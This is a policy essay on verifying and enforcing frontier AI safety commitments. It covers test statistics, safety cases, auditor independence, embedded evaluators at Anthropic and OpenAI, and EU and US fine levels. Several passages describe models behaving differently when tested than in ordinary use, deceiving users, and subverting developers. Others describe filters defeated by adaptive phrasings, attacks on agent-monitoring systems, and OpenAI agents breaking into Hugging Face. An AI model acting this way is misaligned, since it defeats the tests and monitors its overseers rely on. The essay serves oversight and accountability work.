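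Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. They were working for a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, which published the results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the deception only when US regulators refused to approve its models for the following year without an explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to charges including obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents.

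Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, but a model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use during training without anyone intending it, so an investigator who looks for an email that proves intent may find nothing. Comparing test results with ordinary use, the method that exposed Volkswagen, is more useful here. A developer can keep logs of real use, search them for the behaviour its tests were meant to detect, and explain any difference from the test results. If a model never deceives anyone in tests but sometimes does in ordinary use, the test results are poor evidence, whatever the cause.

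### How much a clean run of tests proves

Even a perfect test record has a statistical limit. Suppose a filter fails with some unknown probability p on each attempt, and n independent attempts produce no failures. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck, so the tests rule out large values. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

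(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a company runs n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. After 300 clean trials, the company can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes about 47,000 trials.

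In the cyber case, the filter met the company's 1% limit because testers defeated it in only 3 of 400 attempts. But with three failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 7.8/n, or 1.9% for 400 attempts, so the true rate could be almost twice the limit. The company would have needed about 775 attempts with only three failures to support its claim at the usual level of confidence. If a framework sets a limit but doesn't say how certain the company must be of meeting it, whoever writes up the results decides.

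The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent. If a company writes 300 harmful requests and rewords each one 100 times, it has 30,000 attempts. But a filter that blocks one wording will usually block the others, so these attempts may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which would put the bound closer to 1% than to 0.01%.

The formula assumes that attempts are drawn at random from the same population as the tests, but an attacker who adapts searches for the attempt that works. Suppose one request in a million uses an unusual phrasing that defeats the filter every time. A random sample of 30,000 requests has a 97% chance of missing it. Someone who learns from each refusal may find it in a week, and from then on every attempt that uses it succeeds, including other people's if the phrasing spreads. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports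 that US government testers who examined ChatGPT Agent at first thought the flaws they had found were useless to attackers, then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time.

For safeguards against deliberate misuse, a record of how hard people tried to break them is more useful than a failure rate. It should state the testers' skills, the time they had, their access to the system, what they found and what the company changed afterwards. METR's list of publications includes two examples from 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, and later a METR employee and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times, but this doesn't show that either company broke a rule. A company that can document an attack, the repair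 and a second attack on the repaired system has stronger evidence of compliance than one whose testers found nothing in a single afternoon.

### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

No single test can show how much risk remains, so a developer has to combine many pieces of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writer starts with one overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together support it, and attaches evidence to each. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

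In the cyber case, the overall claim would be that releasing the model does not materially raise the risk of ransomware attacks on hospitals.

| Supporting claim | Evidence in the file | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model cannot break into well-defended infrastructure | No successes in 20 attempts | Better tools that raise the score; even now, 20 clean attempts allow a true rate of up to 14% |
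| Criminals rarely get past the filter | 3 successes in 400 attempts; accounts suspended after three blocked requests | A phrasing that always works |
| Suspended users cannot simply come back | Identity checks | A trade in verified accounts |
| The company would notice a change | Monitoring logs and daily filter checks | An outage that nobody detected |

The main advantage of this format is that critics can challenge one row instead of arguing about whether the model is "safe". They can also see which claims depend on others. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, which began in late 2026, is similarly structured around four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the reasoning would not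 be detectable, an absence of incidents in the logs is much weaker evidence that models have not attempted subversion.

Anthropic published an argument of this kind in 2025, concluding that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR assessed the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

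The objection to safety cases is that the company writing them wants to conclude that its system is safe. Britain's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had missed the key dangers, partly because everyone assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A safety case that contains no unfavourable evidence therefore deserves suspicion. Even a well-made one shows only how large the risk is, not whether the public should accept it.

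### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company or from people it has chosen. The same is true of audits in many industries, and a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat has measured the effect of this arrangement. Industrial plants there with high pollution potential had to choose and pay a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

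In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 for a new audit system and left the rest under the old one. The new system randomly assigned each plant an auditor it could not replace and paid every auditor the same fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff measured a random sample of the emissions again, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were close to these repeat measurements.

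Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors tended to report readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. In response, plants' emissions fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

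Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one. Incompetence can't explain the false readings, because the same firms measured accurately when they had reason to. The experiment provides less evidence about which reform caused the improvement, because random assignment, pooled pay and re-checking all began together.

Gujarat's reforms would be harder to copy for frontier AI. A second technician can measure emissions from the same chimney and get a similar reading, but two good teams testing one model can honestly differ by ten percentage points, as they did in the cyber case. There are also perhaps a dozen frontier developers and not many more qualified evaluators, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a market of auditors. Some evaluators specialise in one kind of risk, so random assignment could send a biologist to test hacking skills.

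Paying evaluators from a common fund and re-checking their work would transfer more easily. Developers could pay into the fund, much as large developers in New York will pay for their supervising office. The fund could then hire a second evaluator to repeat a random tenth of the first one's tests. The AI Office's own evaluations could also serve as a check. Evaluators who expect checks have less reason to please the client.

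### The AI Office's test of independence

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The office presented its proposal to 19 organisations with experience in testing models on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the discussion on 21 October. Participants liked the proposal overall, but asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

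The scores apply to evaluators that companies hire under the Code. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded the experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations, who are covered by separate rules. The Future of Life Institute criticised the independence criteria in the April 2026 draft of those rules as too narrow.

A scoring system would address the influence of money that the Gujarat experiment exposed, but a developer could still choose, among several evaluators with good scores, the one whose methods usually produce the lowest results. To deal with that, the office would have to help choose the evaluator, or at least ask which evaluators a company considered and why it rejected the others.

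### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two developers went further than the Code requires and let outsiders work inside their companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks such evaluators need expertise, including the ability to notice when a model only pretends to be aligned, as well as financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom bank regulators place in the largest banks.

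METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), a Reuters story, describes two lower tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A few days earlier, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

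On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

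| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
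| Talking to staff | Employees may share information much as they would with a colleague | Approved employees; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR may state publicly whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

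Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are credible and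 the work valuable, but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge.

Apollo's rule on conversations with OpenAI staff could greatly limit what it can report about compliance. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a required test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, whereas a regulator with a subpoena doesn't need the company's confirmation. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

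Evaluators also need time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit got two days at OpenAI, later extended to six. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Six days can help establish what happened in one incident, but that is too short to show that a company's usual practice is sound.

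### A risk report that understated the pace of AI research

METR's other work at Anthropic in 2026 is the clearest example of what access can add. Anthropic has committed to much stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded on 5 November that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

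METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. Its best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's analysis of Anthropic's private scores gave a figure of 1.97, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026).

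Anthropic's public figure was literally correct, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader of the August report could easily have thought the threshold was some way off. In November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected of future models. An understatement like the one in August does not necessarily breach SB 53, which has a good-faith exemption, but it shows why investigators should ask for the working figures behind a claim.

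Outsiders still can't properly check METR's finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from its report of about 100 pages. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the published scores support a speed-up of only about 1.4, because one model came from an unusually large training run that gave a one-off jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. Outsiders would need the redacted evidence to settle this disagreement.

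In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against giving it to a regulator bound by confidentiality. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report. The AI Office could probably request it too, if it needed the report to assess Anthropic's compliance with the AI Act.

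METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepts free access to models and computing credits from them. It is funded by donations, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR has handled the pay problem seen in Gujarat better than most auditors, but the company still decides whether to invite it, and no second evaluator repeats its measurements.

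### Grading audits by how much they can prove

An "independent assessment" can mean six days on site or eleven weeks with internal data, and readers can't tell which from the phrase alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such assessments. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely substantially on information from the company. Higher levels give auditors more access, more time and a view of the whole organisation, including its security and decision-making. At the highest, auditors verify continuously and use methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

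Such grades would help a regulator decide how much weight to give an external report. Apollo's four-month assessment, with approved contacts and withheld material, could be useful evidence about the four claims it covers. It could not show that nobody at OpenAI had hidden anything, because it relies on OpenAI for its evidence. METR has wider access at Anthropic, but Anthropic also withheld information in a small number of cases because it considered the material too sensitive.

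The highest level would be expensive and intrusive, and nobody has yet shown that it would work at a company with thousands of employees and AI agents that write most of its code. Auditors with permanent access to model weights and training code would also be an attractive target for spies. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

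Brundage and colleagues also discuss the risks of letting the audited company pay the auditor, and the alternatives. The Gujarat results suggest that who pays deserves as much attention as the depth of access, because the auditors who reported that 93% of chimneys were within the limit could already enter the plants and measure them.

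## How fines are set and whether they outweigh the gain

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer once it has proved that the developer broke the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above 500 million euros.

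The fixed sum could take 30% of a year's revenue from a small developer with a turnover of 50 million euros. For breaches that involve AI systems, the Act caps fines on small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule. A start-up would have to rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

### What the Commission can fine

The European Commission's *Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the current text of the article. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

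- breaks the Act's rules on models, for example by releasing a model with systemic risk without evaluating it;
- ignores a formal request for documents or information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- ignores a measure that the Commission has requested, such as adding safeguards or withdrawing the model;
- refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate.

Only the first ground covers the safety and documentation duties. The rest mostly protect the investigation. Giving them the same ceiling makes sense because a developer with something to hide would refuse access if the fine for refusing were capped at 1% of turnover while a bad test result could lead to a fine of 3%.

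The Commission doesn't need to prove intent, because negligence is enough. In competition cases, the EU courts find a company at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was anticompetitive, even if it didn't know that it was breaking the law. If they read Article 101 of the AI Act the same way, a developer with a legal department and a safety team will rarely avoid a fine by arguing that it wasn't negligent. Fault is harder to judge when a lapse is unintended, such as the gap in its classifiers that Anthropic took eleven months to notice. If a lapse like that breached the Act, the outcome would probably depend on whether routine checks should have caught it.

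When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, along with proportionality. It must also take account of commitments the company made during the case or by signing the Code of Practice. This most likely means that a company that kept most of its commitments pays less, though the article doesn't specify the reduction.

Article 101 of the AI Act gives no formula for calculating fines. In competition cases, the Commission starts with up to 30% of the sales connected to the breach and multiplies that by the number of years the breach lasted. It has no such starting point when a developer skips a safety test, so the developer's lawyers could reasonably predict anything from a few million euros to the ceiling. Article 101 also doesn't list the company's profit from the breach as a factor, although the Act does for fines relating to AI systems. The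 Commission can probably consider that profit anyway, because fines under Article 101 have to be "dissuasive".

### From preliminary findings to a final decision

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, once officials have formally opened a case and believe they can prove a breach, they send the company their preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, with up to 50 pages plus annexes of evidence.

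The company can see the Commission's file only after it receives the findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts get the fullest access, and they must tell the Commission if they take a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation. Three weeks is a short time for experts to examine thousands of test runs. The company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission weighs the request against the delay.

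If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a formal decision. It can reopen the case if the company supplied misleading information or broke its commitments, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

The company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. In competition cases, companies appeal most large fines, and the court rarely increases them. These appeals can take more than a decade. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel 1.06 billion euros in 2009, and the EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022.

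The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Certain steps in the investigation restart the five years, including a request for documents or an invitation to a structured dialogue. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting any time a decision is before the Court. If a developer gives a false answer on 1 March 2027, the Commission has until 1 March 2032 to fine it. If officials then request documents on 1 February 2030, the deadline moves to 1 February 2035, and no later request can push it beyond 1 March 2037. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, a period that can also restart.

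### A separate penalty system for chatbots

In July 2026 the EU added penalties for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, which include ChatGPT and most leading developers' own chatbots. Under Article 75c, inserted by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office can fine the companies behind them on the AI Act's general scale in Article 99. It can also impose periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until the company complies with an order.

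| Breach | Ceiling | Ceiling at a turnover of €10 billion | Daily payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model released without a required evaluation | 3% or €15 million | €300 million | No |
| False answer about a model | 3% or €15 million | €300 million | No |
| Chatbot used for a prohibited practice, such as harmful manipulation | 7% or €35 million | €700 million | Yes, after an order |
| Other breach involving a chatbot, such as not disclosing that it is an AI | 3% or €15 million | €300 million | Yes, after an order |
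| False answer about a chatbot | 1% or €7.5 million | €100 million | Yes, after an order |

The Act's scales of fines are poorly matched. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent and lack adequate safeguards. A developer whose image generator breaks that ban risks a fine of up to 7% of its turnover, while one that never checks whether its model helps people build biological weapons risks up to 3%. The fine for giving regulators a false answer can be up to three times as high if the answer concerns the model rather than the chatbot.

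The daily payments can be up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of 10 billion euros averages about 27.4 million a day, so it would pay at most 1.37 million for each day of delay. At the maximum rate, the payments take 219 days to add up to 3% of annual turnover, whatever the company's size (0.03 × 365 / 0.05). The legislators worded the limit clumsily, and someone could read it as 5% of *annual* turnover per day. For this company that would be 500 million euros a day, which a court would be unlikely to accept as proportionate.

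The Commission does not seem able to impose daily penalty payments for breaches of the model duties. Article 101 mentions such payments once, in the sentence on how to set "the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the July implementing regulation mentions them in its time limits. But neither text gives the Commission the power to impose them on a model provider or sets a rate, and EU law requires a clear legal basis for a penalty. The mentions may be left over from an earlier draft. Article 75c, by contrast, lists seven things that the AI Office can compel with daily payments, such as submitting to an inspection. If a developer refuses to hand over its model for testing, the Commission can therefore fine it once and treat a long refusal as more serious, but the fine does not increase automatically each day.

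Under the chatbot rules, the AI Office can also recover the full cost of its supervision from a company that broke the rules, and must publish its decisions with the company's name and any penalty. Under Article 101, the Commission only has to tell the member states' AI Board about a fine, although it usually announces large fines anyway.

On 12 October 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on the detailed procedure for chatbot cases (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Under the draft, six investigative steps restart the five-year limit, up to the same ten-year cap. The Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute broadly supported the time limits but asked for better protection of third parties who give the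 Commission information.

### Ceilings in other laws and bills

The maximum fines in force in the United States are fixed sums that don't depend on a company's size. SB 53 sets a maximum of 1 million dollars per violation. An earlier version of the bill set it at 10 million, and according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the amendments that reduced it also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The changes therefore lowered both the penalty and the chance that someone would report a breach. New York's legislature passed a maximum of 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones, but the 2026 amendment cut these to 1 million and 3 million.

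Members of Congress have proposed penalties that accumulate daily. Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI safety board (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). Its civil penalties would reach $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which the US attorney general or participating state attorneys general could enforce (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026).

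Two Senate bills set a minimum fine instead. Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. The penalty would be at least 100,000 dollars a day while the model remains available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set the minimum at one million dollars a day.

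A proposed successor to New York's RAISE Act would set fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Penalty | One violation lasting 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million |
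| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million or $3 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force, with a grace period for fines | Up to 30 million won | About $20,000 |
| Warner, Schatz and Kim's bill | Proposed | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | $22.5 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Up to $1 million per violation per day | $90 million |
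| Secure A.I. Development Act | Proposed | At least $100,000 a day | At least $9 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed | At least $1 million a day | At least $90 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Proposed | Up to $1 million a day, then $3 million a day for later violations | $90 million or $270 million |

The last column counts a continuous breach under SB 53 or the RAISE Act as one violation. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, and an attorney general could argue that a company commits a new one with each release or each false statement. In South Korea, a developer that neglects its safety duties faces a fine only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem.

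The four federal bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Congress could also weaken the state penalties. A House discussion draft would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard test in his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. Someone who cares only about money breaks a rule if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the probability of paying it multiplied by its size. With p for the probability, F for the fine and G for the gain, a fine deters when:

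p × F > G

Suppose a developer with a turnover of 10 billion euros could earn an extra 200 million by skipping a month of safety testing to release a model early. Its maximum fine under Article 101 would be 300 million euros. For that fine to deter the developer, p, the probability of being fined, must exceed 200 / 300, or two thirds.

That is a high bar because the regulator has to notice the breach, prove it and win in court. If its chances at each step are 60%, 80% and 80%, the probability of a fine is about 38%. The expected fine is then 115 million euros, which is less than the gain from the early release. Even this assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum. A fine of 150 million, half the maximum, would be less than the gain even if the company were certain to pay it.

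Delay weakens the fine further. If the company can earn 10% a year on its money and pays five years after the release, a fine of 300 million euros costs it only about 186 million in release-date terms (300 / 1.1^5). That is less than the gain, so the maximum fine would no longer be enough even if it were certain to be imposed.

A company with steady revenue that pays immediately loses at most 3% of its annual turnover to a single maximum fine, which is about 11 days' revenue. If it gains more than that by breaking a rule, the fine alone can't deter it.

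Under California's maximum of one million dollars, treating a dollar as equal to a euro, even a certain fine would be smaller than the gain. The company earns a million in about 53 minutes. The penalties would match the gain only if a court imposed the maximum for each of 200 separate violations. The original ceiling of 10 million would have covered only 5% of the gain.

But fulfilling many duties costs far less than delaying a release. If publishing a transparency report costs a developer 100,000 dollars in staff time, a one-million-dollar penalty deters skipping it whenever the chance of paying exceeds 10%. Anyone can see that a report is missing, so the chance should be well above 10%. SB 53's ceiling is therefore probably adequate for routine paperwork but inadequate for commitments that delay a launch, such as testing a model for another month.

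The two systems therefore need different fixes. In the EU case, raising the probability of a fine from 38% to 70% would make early release unprofitable on average, so additional investigators could make the existing ceiling an effective deterrent. More investigators would not help with a 200-million gain in California, because even a certain fine would be smaller than the gain. Illinois's new frontier AI law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires annual third-party audits, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Such audits raise the probability of detection, but this deters violations only if the penalty is large enough.

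Becker's test seems to suggest simply raising the maximum fine, since writing a larger fine into a statute costs less than employing inspectors. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the 2025 Senate bill's fine of at least one million dollars a day would hurt even the largest companies. Over a year, the fine would total at least 365 million dollars. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion dollars, that is at least 3.65% of turnover, slightly above the EU maximum, and the total would keep rising each day.

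Very large penalties have drawbacks. Regulators rely heavily on developers' own incident reports, and a developer that fears a ruinous fine has more reason not to report. A judge may also demand stronger proof before imposing one. If every breach carries the same enormous penalty, a company that has already missed a deadline has little reason to avoid a worse breach. A company can also withdraw from the EU market. If it earns a fifth of its revenue there, a fine of 3% of its annual worldwide revenue equals 15% of its annual EU revenue, which is a serious loss but probably not enough on its own to make a profitable developer leave.

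### Revenue that grows faster than the ceiling

These calculations assume steady revenue, which no leading AI company has. OpenAI's revenue was about 3.7 billion dollars in 2024, according to press reports. By the end of 2025 it was bringing in more than 20 billion dollars a year, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. If the Commission had been able to issue fines in December 2025, it could have fined OpenAI at most 3% of its 2024 revenue, or 111 million dollars. OpenAI was then bringing in that much in about two days, whereas a company with steady revenue would need 11 days to bring in 3% of a year's revenue.

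Waiting a year would have raised the ceiling considerably. OpenAI's full-year revenue for 2025 was about 13 billion dollars, so a fine imposed in 2026 could have reached roughly 390 million dollars. Article 101 doesn't say whether "the preceding financial year" means the year before the breach or the year before the decision. EU competition law has similar wording, and the courts have generally used the year before the decision. If they do the same here, a slow investigation raises the ceiling for a fast-growing company, which can more than make up for the delay in payment.

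That works only while the company keeps growing. Executives planning a release also don't know what their turnover will be when a fine is decided, and they may compare the gain with today's maximum fine. A developer competing for first place in a growing market may also expect an early launch to bring in far more than 11 days' revenue, because customers who build their products on its model tend to stay.

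The maximum fine for a developer that belongs to a larger group depends on whose revenue counts. Alphabet, which owns Google, took in more than 400 billion dollars in 2025, so 3% of the group's turnover would be over 12 billion dollars. Article 101 refers to the turnover of the "provider", while fines in competition law are based on the turnover of the whole corporate group. The Commission would presumably argue for using group turnover here too. If a court limited the base to an AI subsidiary that earns little on its own, the ceiling could fall to 15 million euros.

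### Reputation, repeat offences and managers

Besides the fine, a company that breaks the rules may lose business customers to competitors and pay more for insurance. In the European example, with a 38% chance of punishment, a company found in breach would have to lose about 221 million euros in business, on top of the fine, before skipping the tests became unprofitable. A loss that large is plausible for a developer that sells to banks and hospitals based on its safety record, but less so for the maker of a popular consumer chatbot, whose users may never hear about a missed test. If a leak makes the breach public, the company bears some of these losses even if it is never fined.

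Deterrence is easier when a company expects further chances to break the rules, because a company that has been fined once can expect closer attention. A developer might expect three more chances to release early, each worth 85 million euros on average after expected fines. If it is caught now and officials then watch it too closely for it to try again, it also loses those 255 million. The expected cost of the first breach rises to 0.384 × (300 + 255), or about 213 million euros, just above the 200 million gain. A fine that looked too small can therefore deter, provided the regulator follows up. The AI Office has so few safety staff that watching one company closely leaves less attention for the others.

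New York's Act triples its maximum penalty to three million dollars for later violations, but that is still 1.5% of the gain in the example. Article 101 has no separate rate for repeat offenders.

Becker's test also treats the company as one person, but the people who choose a launch date have their own interests. A head of product might receive a bonus of 500,000 euros for launching on time and have left the company by the time it pays a fine. Even if she stays and owns 0.01% of the shares, a 300-million-euro fine costs her only about 30,000 euros. Doubling the fine would hardly change her choice. Having to repay the bonus would change it, and a rule that holds her personally responsible might too. The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would move in this direction by requiring a senior officer to certify a company's filings.

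Managers can also be more cautious than a comparison of the fine with the gain would suggest. An executive who has to explain an official finding to the board may worry about a fine of a few million euros, even if that is a small sum for the company. A legal penalty of any size also strengthens the safety team's case in meetings, because pointing out that a plan is illegal settles some discussions that calling it unwise would not. The one-million-dollar ceiling may therefore have some effect even when the gain is larger, though how much probably depends on the company.

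### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can also increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to stay with them. For four weeks they only counted late arrivals. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

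In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini report that late arrivals at the six centres that introduced a fine roughly doubled over the following weeks. There was no such increase at the four other centres. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but parents continued to arrive late at the higher rate.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Before the fine, parents didn't know how the centre would react if they were often late, and some may have feared losing their place. From the fine, they learned that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. The fine may also have led parents who had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher to see themselves as buying an extra service, and they didn't go back to feeling guilty when the fine ended.

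The first explanation applies fairly easily to frontier AI. Before SB 53, a developer couldn't predict the consequences of breaking its own safety framework. Now it can budget for a maximum fine of one million dollars, and a manager who wants to launch can cite that figure. The wide range of possible fines under Article 101 has the advantage of making such budgeting harder, though it also makes legal advice harder to give.

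The comparison with parents who pick up their children late is weaker when it comes to guilt. Those parents knew the teacher they were keeping late, while large companies already budget for fines and lawsuits. But the voluntary safety commitments that preceded these laws relied partly on staff who thought that breaking them would be wrong. If executives begin to describe a skipped test as a million-dollar expense, those employees may lose some of their influence, and repealing the penalty might not restore it.

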